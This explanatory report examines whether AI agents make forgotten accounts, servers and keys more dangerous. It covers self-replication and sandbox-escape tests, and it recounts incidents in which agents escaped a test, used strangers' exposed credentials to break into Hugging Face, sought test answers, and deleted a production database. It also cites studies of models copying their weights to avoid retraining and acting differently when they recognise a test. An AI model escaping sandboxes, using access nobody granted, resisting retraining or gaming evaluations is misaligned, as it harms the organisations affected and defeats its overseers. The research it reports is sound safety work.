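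The sellers behind 5socks advertised 7,000 proxies, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. CyberScoop reports that Black Lotus Labs saw an average of about 1,000 infected devices a week in contact with the controlling servers. The researchers may have seen only part of the network, but their count is based on observation. These figures don't measure how long a typical router stayed infected.

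### Growth after the takedowns

JDY, one part of the KV Botnet, survived the FBI's operation. Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups use it to look for vulnerable systems, mostly on networks belonging to the US military and associated bodies. Black Lotus Labs counted about 650 devices in it in January 2024 and more than 1,500 in June 2026. At first it contained only two models of Cisco router, but by 2026 it included equipment from at least seven manufacturers, so replacing those two models everywhere would no longer have stopped it.

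Volt Typhoon had started building a second network, which Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train, before the FBI disabled part of its first one in December 2023. It used Silent Train more heavily after that operation. Zorz (2026) reports in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* that Silent Train combines home and small-office routers with security appliances and servers hijacked from companies. Zorz does not say whether the company equipment was old or forgotten.

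The group used Silent Train to attack systems that manage many of a company's machines at once. In several cases it exploited flaws that had no fix yet, so up-to-date software would not have protected the targets. Retiring old routers would make these networks more expensive to build, but a well-funded state group has shown that it can find other devices. Criminal services that compete on price may find the added expense harder to absorb.

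### Hijacked computing power

A hijacked router is valuable mainly for its address, because it has little computing power. Attackers who want computing power turn to cloud machines and AI servers, often to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by running calculations on computers the victim pays for. The victim's bill rises at once if the attackers use a leftover key to start new machines. It may not change if they run their programs on an idle machine that the company already rents by the hour, because many cloud machines cost the same whether or not they are busy.

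The second kind of theft is therefore harder to notice on a machine that nobody looks after. It is also harder to attribute to neglect, because a mining program on a cloud server proves that someone hijacked the server but not that the company had forgotten it.

### Why breach statistics rarely measure forgetting

The Colonial attack became famous because it disrupted fuel supplies, and the state agency's breach came to light because stolen documents appeared online. If an intruder uses an old account quietly and leaves, the breach may never be recorded. Companies with old VPN profiles that nobody has attacked won't be recorded either. The known breaches therefore can't be used to calculate a rate, such as the chance that a forgotten account will lead to a break-in within a year.

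It is also hard to say how much forgetting contributed to these attacks. Colonial, Microsoft's test area and the affected Snowflake customers all lacked multifactor authentication, which might have stopped all three attacks even with the old access still in place. Forgetting could explain the omission in the first two cases, since staff apply a new login rule to the accounts they know about. It explains the Snowflake cases less well, because those customers did not require multifactor authentication for any database user.

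Annual breach reports usually sort incidents by how the intruder got in. All four of these cases count as stolen or guessed credentials, the same category as break-ins through accounts in regular use. The hijacked routers mostly count as exploited software flaws, a category that also includes systems in daily use whose operators were late with a fix.

A 2026 breach of the FBI's jobs site belongs to that last group. A contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had missed a fix for PeopleSoft, a widely used personnel system, and the extortion group ShinyHunters broke in and exposed the personal information of thousands of FBI employees. The FBI removed the contractor, according to *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026). The site was neglected but not forgotten, since it was in use and the FBI knew whom to hold responsible. A statistic on missed fixes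 would count it together with a router that nobody had thought about for ten years.

Investigators would have to record two things to count forgetting as a cause: when someone last had a legitimate use for the account or device, and whether anyone was responsible for it at the time of the intrusion. Police could do this more easily for routers than for accounts, because manufacturers publish end-of-support dates. The SocksEscort notice lists the 20 most common models, but not the share of the 369,000 devices that were past those dates.

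## Controlled tests of AI agents that take access or copy themselves

The people in those cases broke in deliberately. An AI agent might do so because someone ordered it to, or because the access would help it finish an ordinary job. Researchers measure ability by ordering an agent to take access or computing power and counting how often it succeeds. To measure inclination, they give it some other task and watch whether it takes access that nobody offered. The results can differ widely, since a capable model may never take access unasked and a weak one may often try and fail.

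Some tests concern self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which can take up more than 100 gigabytes. It also needs the software that lets the model use tools, and a machine with GPUs powerful enough to run the model.

### Breaking in and copying on instruction

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, and six Claude and GPT models, whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. The table covers the 618 runs against the first target.

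| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
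| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The paper's headline rates exclude runs that the models refused, which is reasonable in a test of ability but makes some models look more alike than they are. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse. Across all runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% and GPT-5.4 in 15%. Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself, while the Claude and GPT agents, which have no access to their own weights, installed the largest of the Qwen models. The Claude and GPT results therefore show skill at setting up a model on a captured machine, which is close to self-replication but not the same.

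Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run they did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The rise from 6% to 81% across those three models therefore came almost entirely from better copying. The break-in matters more to a company with a neglected server, but these targets were too easy for the test to separate good intruders from mediocre ones.

Some copies went on to make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of its runs against a second target and 6% of its runs against a third, excluding refusals. Multiplying its success rates for the three targets gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing a whole chain. But the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a three-step chain across machines in four countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after launch. That one demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not how often it would work.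 Refusals were also erratic, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refusing 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

The test servers were much easier to break into than most company networks should be. Each had one deliberate flaw that took little skill to exploit, and none had the usual defences, such as software to detect intruders. Each stored a login to the underlying machine where the flaw would expose it, which Air and colleagues say real web applications rarely do. The agents knew the target's name from the start, and every target had the GPUs and disk space that the copy needed. The researchers think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding a server like these that is within reach and easy to break into. Most of the comatose servers that Koomey and Taylor counted presumably lacked the necessary GPUs.

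*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated up to the end of January 2026. In hacking exercises, models quickly solved easy and moderately hard problems but consistently failed those that required long plans. Newer models are more skilled. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any the company had released.

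The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. RepliBench, the institute's published set of replication tests, scores separate skills such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task.

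Scoring each stage separately can make the whole sequence look easier to complete than it is. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs on the first target, at least half of the attempts that reached each stage passed it, but only 19% completed the sequence. However, the AISI figures stop in 2025, before the release of Opus 4.6, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### Copying without an instruction

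According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication while models' ability to self-replicate was rising. Other researchers saw models try to copy themselves in situations that gave them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

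An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), also described by Air and colleagues, shows most clearly how much the situation matters. Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after further training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, versus 0.5% in the comparison group. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often a model doing office work would copy its weights.

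Liu and colleagues define self-replication strictly, as putting a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision. Their February 2026 edition adds a scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination, designed to bring out "survival-driven behaviors". If a model had copied itself in that scenario, it would have shown a dangerous response to the threat, but not a tendency to seek out spare computers when unthreatened.

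### Siren and the use of outside credentials

A more common risk than self-replication is that an agent finds a useful credential and uses it. Anthropic tests for this with Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers placed something outside each sandbox that would help the model finish its task.

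*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some task descriptions add pressure, such as urgency, but none includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox around the first protects real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic's products have.

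The test records three levels of behaviour: trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 reached the third level, which amounts to misuse, in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6% and 1.6%. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, 0.6% is about 10 scenarios and 1.6% is about 27. Counts this small are a weak basis for ranking the newest models.

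Anthropic classifies a use as misuse according to what it considers reasonable authorisation. That judgement is open to dispute, because no scenario authorised outside access. The misuse rate leaves out uses with a plausible excuse, but a company whose credential an agent had used would want to know about those too.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). The Siren figures show a clearer improvement in what the models do after reaching outside, with misuse falling from about one scenario in four to fewer than one in sixty. The result also matters for ordinary users because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

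The misuse rates for the newest models are near the low end of the 1% to 6% range that Lim and Neo found with a colleague's credential. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two experiments gave agents different tasks and opportunities for misuse.

In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and to stop and report if they lacked access. The newest models then made such attempts in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. When Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and checked each command before it ran, the misuse rate was 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the five other models tested. But in Liu and colleagues' tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools, explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. An instruction to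 stop at a known boundary is probably easier to follow than a general reminder to be safe.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent would misuse access at work, as Anthropic cautions. In the company's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring detected the model working around safety checks or faulty permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined, according to the system card. The same model misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios. The rates can differ this much because every Siren scenario has a weak barrier with something useful behind it, and most ordinary work has neither.

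### Whether the models noticed the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would when deployed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

cheema discusses a separate audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in which Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that it both treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

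Test recognition could make measured misuse rates much too low. Suppose a model recognises nine scenarios in ten as tests and never misuses anything in those. An overall misuse rate of 1% would then mean a rate of 10% in the scenarios it took for real work. Recognition could also make the measured rate too high, because a model that takes a scenario for an exercise may treat using the bait as harmless.

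Awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in Siren, though. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in the audit, at 35% and 36%, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in 12.7% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. Something else probably changed, unless Opus 5.5 was much better at recognising Siren in particular. Anthropic's researchers suspect that training on limits and boundaries helped, but 杨 reports that they have not fully established the cause.

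XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had this argument over another test. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Comparing test scenarios with records of real work that contain a similar temptation could help answer this. Such records are scarce, and companies have reasons not to share them.

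### No forgotten assets among the targets

None of the tests described here is known to have included a truly forgotten asset. The servers in the self-replication study were new, and their owners knew what was on them. A researcher planted the credentials and files in Siren. They may look like leftovers to the agent, but they were never needed for real work, and the people running the test record what happens to them. The tests therefore don't measure how long an agent could use a neglected machine before anyone noticed.

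These tests also don't show whether signs of neglect change an agent's behaviour. An agent might be more willing to use a credential whose owner left two years ago, since nobody seems to need it, or it might take the owner's absence as a reason to stop and ask. Researchers could test this without touching a real company's systems. They could run the same task with two versions of a planted credential, one belonging to a current colleague and one with records showing that its project had closed, and compare how often agents used each.

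An agent tested on the real internet could find real forgotten assets, but the test's designers would lose control of what it touched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI hacking exercise with internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

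## Incidents in which AI agents used leftover or exposed access

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used strangers' exposed credentials, took over an application hosted on a cloud service, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. In some other incidents, an agent was doing ordinary work for its owner, and in others a criminal had sent it to break in. The attacks that criminals ordered show what such access makes possible, but not whether an agent would use it without being told to.

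### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left their test environment and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and tried to get them.

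OpenAI says the episode began on 8 July and the break-in took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents spent more than two and a half days inside its systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services*. Most of those actions failed.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the episode began. It connected this activity to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July.

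Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. At the time, it was still checking whether they had reached customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

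The agents seem to have avoided destroying anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that every potentially destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was marked as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It seemed to him that the agents were working out what they could do.

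The agents had found exposed credentials belonging to some Hugging Face users, and they got in by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws. Closing every departed employee's account would not have fixed either problem.

### Accounts on four other services

A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. They only read from the remaining two, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had also entered a few accounts during other evaluations.

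OpenAI's later technical report gives more detail about an account the agents used for storage but does not name the service. The agents had the account's credential by 9 July and used the account until 13 July to keep more credentials and other material for the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that one account.

The agents also used an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power. According to OpenAI, the application did not require a login, and an agent took control of it and used it to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had "published an unauthenticated endpoint that allowed anyone on the internet" to run code there. Bubna added that the customer's code had a vulnerability but that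 Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI agrees, and Hugging Face revised its account of the incident to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

The published evidence supports only the claim that the agents used individual customers' accounts and one customer's application. Some coverage suggested broader breaches. The Record's headline says the agent broke into additional services, and Axios calls the Modal case a hack on an outside firm. Modal could presumably have warned its customer or blocked applications that didn't require a login, but the customer had created the opening.

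The Modal application may be one of the four accounts. OpenAI's July statement lists an account that served as a relay, and its technical report describes the Modal application as a relay too. If the two are the same, the agents needed exposed credentials for only three of the four accounts, because the Modal application had no login.

The credentials for these accounts were certainly exposed, but nothing published shows that the owners had forgotten the accounts. Leaked keys often work for years, so some may well have been old, though it is unknown whether any were stale. It is also unclear whether the Modal application, which was reachable from outside and useful to an intruder, had been forgotten. Its owner may have abandoned it after a trial, or may still have been using it and seen no need for a login.

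Most of what is known about the four accounts comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the damage as limited. Modal and Hugging Face have confirmed parts of what OpenAI reported, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The statement that the agents only read from two of the accounts still rests on OpenAI's own review.

The test also encouraged hacking more than most tasks would, because the agents were assigned to exploit software and ran without the protections in OpenAI's products. An agent doing office work would have had less reason to look for other people's credentials. But the assignment did not authorise the use of strangers' accounts, and in controlled tests, agents have used credentials that nobody offered them while doing more ordinary tasks.

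In its security lessons, OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that reviewing each weakness separately would miss. The storage account's owner, for example, might reasonably have ranked its leaked credential as a small problem, since the account was minor and there may have been little in it to steal. But the account was useful to the agents as a place to keep material for an attack on another company.

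### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the production database.

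Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation that Railway's API allowed. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups Railway kept with the volume. The latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

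The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane wrote that PocketOS had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were operating with large gaps in their records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the 30 hours as the length of an outage.

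Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, although the rental firms lost a working day to the confusion.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one effectively had full access. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could restrict a token to a workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

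Abdelwahab and Crane are both partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. A token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the production database. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage its live service's domains, and a token that worked there could probably have deleted the live database too. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for a login method meant for other companies' applications.

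Railway has since changed its programming interface to hold deletions for 48 hours, so that customers can undo them. The interface used to carry out deletions at once, although Railway's website already had the delay.

The token gave overly broad access. It was on a machine where the agent was allowed to work, and there is no sign that any outsider had read it. It was long-lived, but neither account establishes that it was stale, because PocketOS may still have been using it to manage domains. Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Not knowing a token's permissions is a different failure from forgetting that the token exists. An audit for unused keys would have missed this one if the company had recently used it to add a domain.

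In a written "confession" that Crane quotes at length, the agent states that it guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, in response to a question, so it may not describe what led to the action. Crane was also writing during a crisis, after contacting lawyers, and Railway's article promotes the company's own tools for agents. Both accounts agree, though, that the agent found the token by itself and that the token gave far more access than its purpose required.

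### Attacks that began with software flaws or leaked keys

The remaining cases come from two security companies, Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks (through its research team, Unit 42). Both sell protection against such attacks and describe only incidents they happened to see, so the cases can't show how common these attacks are. In every case, a person decided to attack and left part of the work to AI.

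*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who entered an organisation's Amazon cloud account on 28 November 2025, using working credentials that the organisation had left in public storage. Overly broad permissions helped the attacker quickly gain administrator rights, and the attacker eventually controlled five users and six roles. The attacker also copied internal data and ran AI models at the organisation's expense.

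The attacker also started a new machine with powerful GPUs on the victim's bill, rather than using an idle one that the organisation had forgotten. It cost $32.77 an hour, and the attacker shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. The account behind the original credentials could have been in regular use. Brucato and Clark call them "test credentials", which might suggest leftovers, but they also think the victim had deliberately created the account to automate its work with AI models.

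The evidence that AI was involved is indirect. The attacker's code referred to an Anthropic code repository that does not exist, and the attacker tried account numbers that looked invented. Language models often make such mistakes. The speed of the attack also fits this explanation, although a person with ready-made scripts can be fast too.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which the attacker told investigators during negotiations that AI agents had done the work. Agents searched the company's private code and extracted tokens and passwords that programmers had written into it. The attacker used these to reach the system where the company kept its most powerful credentials, and then used the company's own AI services to support the rest of the operation.

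Unit 42 estimates that the attack took less than 10 hours, compared with around two weeks for human operators. The agents also produced an 80-page report on the company's security faults. They tried to plant hidden changes in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but strict rules on code changes blocked them. The attacker had entered through a public programming interface, so the tokens were useful only after the first break-in. Unit 42 does not say whether those tokens were still needed.

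On 10 May 2026, Sysdig recorded another attack that spread through stored credentials. Clark (2026) reports in *AI agent at the wheel* that the attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. An agent then used credentials found on the compromised machine to reach an internal database and copy its contents. Clark infers that an AI was choosing the steps as it went, partly because it left a planning note among its commands and guessed what was in a database it had not seen before.

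The attack lasted 69 minutes, from 18:23 to 19:32, according to the Sysdig timeline that Clark prints. The last stage, in which the agent copied the database, took less than two minutes. Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, and *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) repeats that error, but the difference hardly matters to a victim.

The incident that comes closest to involving a forgotten asset is a ransomware operation from late June 2026, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. The attacker got in through a known flaw in a machine running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and an agent then attacked a separate production server. According to ManageEngine, the agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and never stored the key. Paying the ransom might therefore not have restored them.

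CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Sysdig's research director, Michael Clark, as saying that the model's own decisions drove the attack from start to finish. Clark also says that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. Someone had also given the agent an administrator's password, which it used to log in to the victim's database. The password did not come from the systems Sysdig observed and probably came from an earlier break-in.

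The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the Langflow flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. More than a year later, the machine still lacked the fix. In July 2026, Sysdig reported that the attacker had returned to the same machine with improved software. Since the machine stayed open for so long, even after an attack, it may well have had nobody looking after it. Or it may have been a decoy, since security companies often run vulnerable machines to observe attackers. The victim's name is not public, so outsiders can't check whether anyone was responsible for the machine.

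Sysdig notes that the configuration software on JADEPUFFER's main target, a production server, comes with a default key for signing login tokens. That key has been public since 2020, and many operators have never changed it. An unchanged key is an exposed credential from the day of installation, even if staff otherwise maintain the server carefully.

In another campaign, the AI agent chose its own targets and failed to break into any of them. Unit 42 reports that the operator, based in Zhuhai, China, gave an agent running on the DeepSeek model an initial task in May 2026. The agent looked for systems with known flaws, and when its attempts on one product failed, it moved on to another. From about 25,000 possible systems in China, it sampled roughly 100 and examined about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but their settings required a login at the point the agent needed to exploit.

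Unit 42 calls this a narrow margin, since weaker settings would have let the agent in. Three systems are too few to judge how often that would happen. The operator had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 marimo servers. The operator tried more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack. Researchers learned this because the agent had accidentally made the operator's files public.

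*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, points out that academics and administrators often install this kind of software without telling the central IT department. Some of the targets could therefore have been missing from their organisations' records. That is a reasonable guess about universities, but Unit 42's findings concern software versions and settings and don't establish who maintained the machines.

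### How many of the assets were forgotten

None of the seven incidents is a confirmed case of an AI agent using a forgotten asset. JADEPUFFER's Langflow machine is a possible one.

The evidence on exposed and overly broad access is much stronger. Such access provided an initial opening in three incidents: the OpenAI tests, PocketOS and the November 2025 cloud intrusion. In three more, attackers first used a software flaw or a public interface, then relied on credentials they had found or stolen. The seventh was the campaign in which the agent chose its own targets. That campaign depended on known flaws, and the agent's part failed.

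| Incident | Opening | Was the asset forgotten? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Exposed credentials, an application without a login, and new software flaws | Not shown for the outside accounts or the application |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with far too much power | No for the database, not shown for the token |
| Cloud intrusion, November 2025 | Exposed credentials, then overly broad permissions | Not shown, and the account may have been in use |
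| Ransomware attack investigated by Unit 42 | A public interface, then tokens stored in private code | Not shown |
| marimo server, May 2026 | A known flaw, then stored credentials | Not shown |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | A known flaw, then a password obtained elsewhere | Possibly, for the Langflow machine |
| Campaign with self-chosen targets, May 2026 | Known flaws, which the agent failed to exploit | Not shown |

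## Whether AI agents make forgotten resources more dangerous

No published incident clearly shows an AI agent using a forgotten asset, so the claim that agents make such assets more dangerous still rests on an argument. It has five premises:

1. Organisations have many forgotten machines, accounts and keys.
2. Agents search patiently and cheaply, so openings too minor for a human attacker become worth using.
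3. An agent could do something useful with what it found.
4. The owner would not notice.
5. All of this would add to what human attackers already do.

### METR's account of replicating agents

Much of the concern goes back to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's combined ability to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; use money or other resources to get more computing power; and install itself on new systems and improve itself. METR did not include the ability to escape from the developer because it wanted the definition to also cover models with leaked or stolen weights.

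In 2024 METR developed this into its "rogue replication" threat model. Air and colleagues summarise the model as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, explains that these agents would be different because monitoring a company's AI service or shutting down its servers would no longer stop them. Forgotten machines play little part in the 2023 definition, which describes a system that earns money and pays for computing power. A neglected server could at most count among the "other resources".

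METR estimated that replication would require an agent to handle tasks lasting weeks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, METR found in 2025 that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, far below that threshold. Air and colleagues cite a later METR finding that this task length doubles roughly every four months, which would bring it to about 36 hours, or nearly one working week, by the end of 2026. The threshold is uncertain because small open models have already copied themselves between easy targets when told to.

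AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then in 2024 made it a "checkpoint" without that consequence, and in 2026 removed it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer holds up releases. METR has also turned to a nearer problem: *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An agent working inside one of these companies already has powerful computers around it, so it would have little use for a forgotten server elsewhere.

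### How many forgotten resources an agent could reach

The premise that forgotten resources are plentiful has the best evidence. Koomey and Taylor's estimate that a quarter of servers were comatose may be old and imprecise, but vendors and auditors keep finding stale accounts and old keys. The objection is that most of these counts don't show whether an outsider could connect to the resources counted.

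That objection is stronger for machines than for keys. A server on an internal network may be unreachable from outside, but cloud providers deliberately put their control interfaces on the internet. Datadog points out that an attacker can therefore use a stolen cloud credential from anywhere, unless the owner has restricted where it works.

AI may also be making neglected machines more dangerous even when no agent is looking for them. Datadog found that the median cloud service had 4 serious known flaws in its software components in February 2026 and 16 in November, a rise it links to AI models that are good at finding flaws. Customers were monitoring these services, and the owners could install fixes as they appeared. On a machine that nobody maintains, every newly published flaw stays unfixed, and human attackers can read about it too.

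### Whether small openings become worth using

The economic case comes from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which models an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software.

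Suppose an attack earns $1 per user and the target program has 10,000 users. If the attack costs $20,000 to develop, the attacker loses $10,000. If a language model cuts that cost to $1,000, the attacker makes $9,000. A forgotten server is an extreme case because it may be the only one of its kind, so examining it would have to cost very little for an attack to be profitable.

Carlini and colleagues compared how well a language model and a standard data-protection tool found passwords in half a million emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its findings were correct. The model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but it cost about $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. The researchers acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices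 to change that.

Searching for forgotten resources took little effort even before AI agents, however. Datadog notes that existing security tools find exposed keys and overly broad credentials reliably and at scale. An agent's advantage would be its ability to work out what a key gives access to and to keep trying when the first attempt fails.

There is some evidence of such persistence. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent in training could not find a protein database file it needed. It tried to get the file with a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token, which few human attackers would bother to do for a file like that.

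The July agents behaved similarly when they got stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in their hacking test (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. This shows that agents can be patient, but OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products do, so their patience may take a lot of computing power.

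### What an agent could do with an old machine

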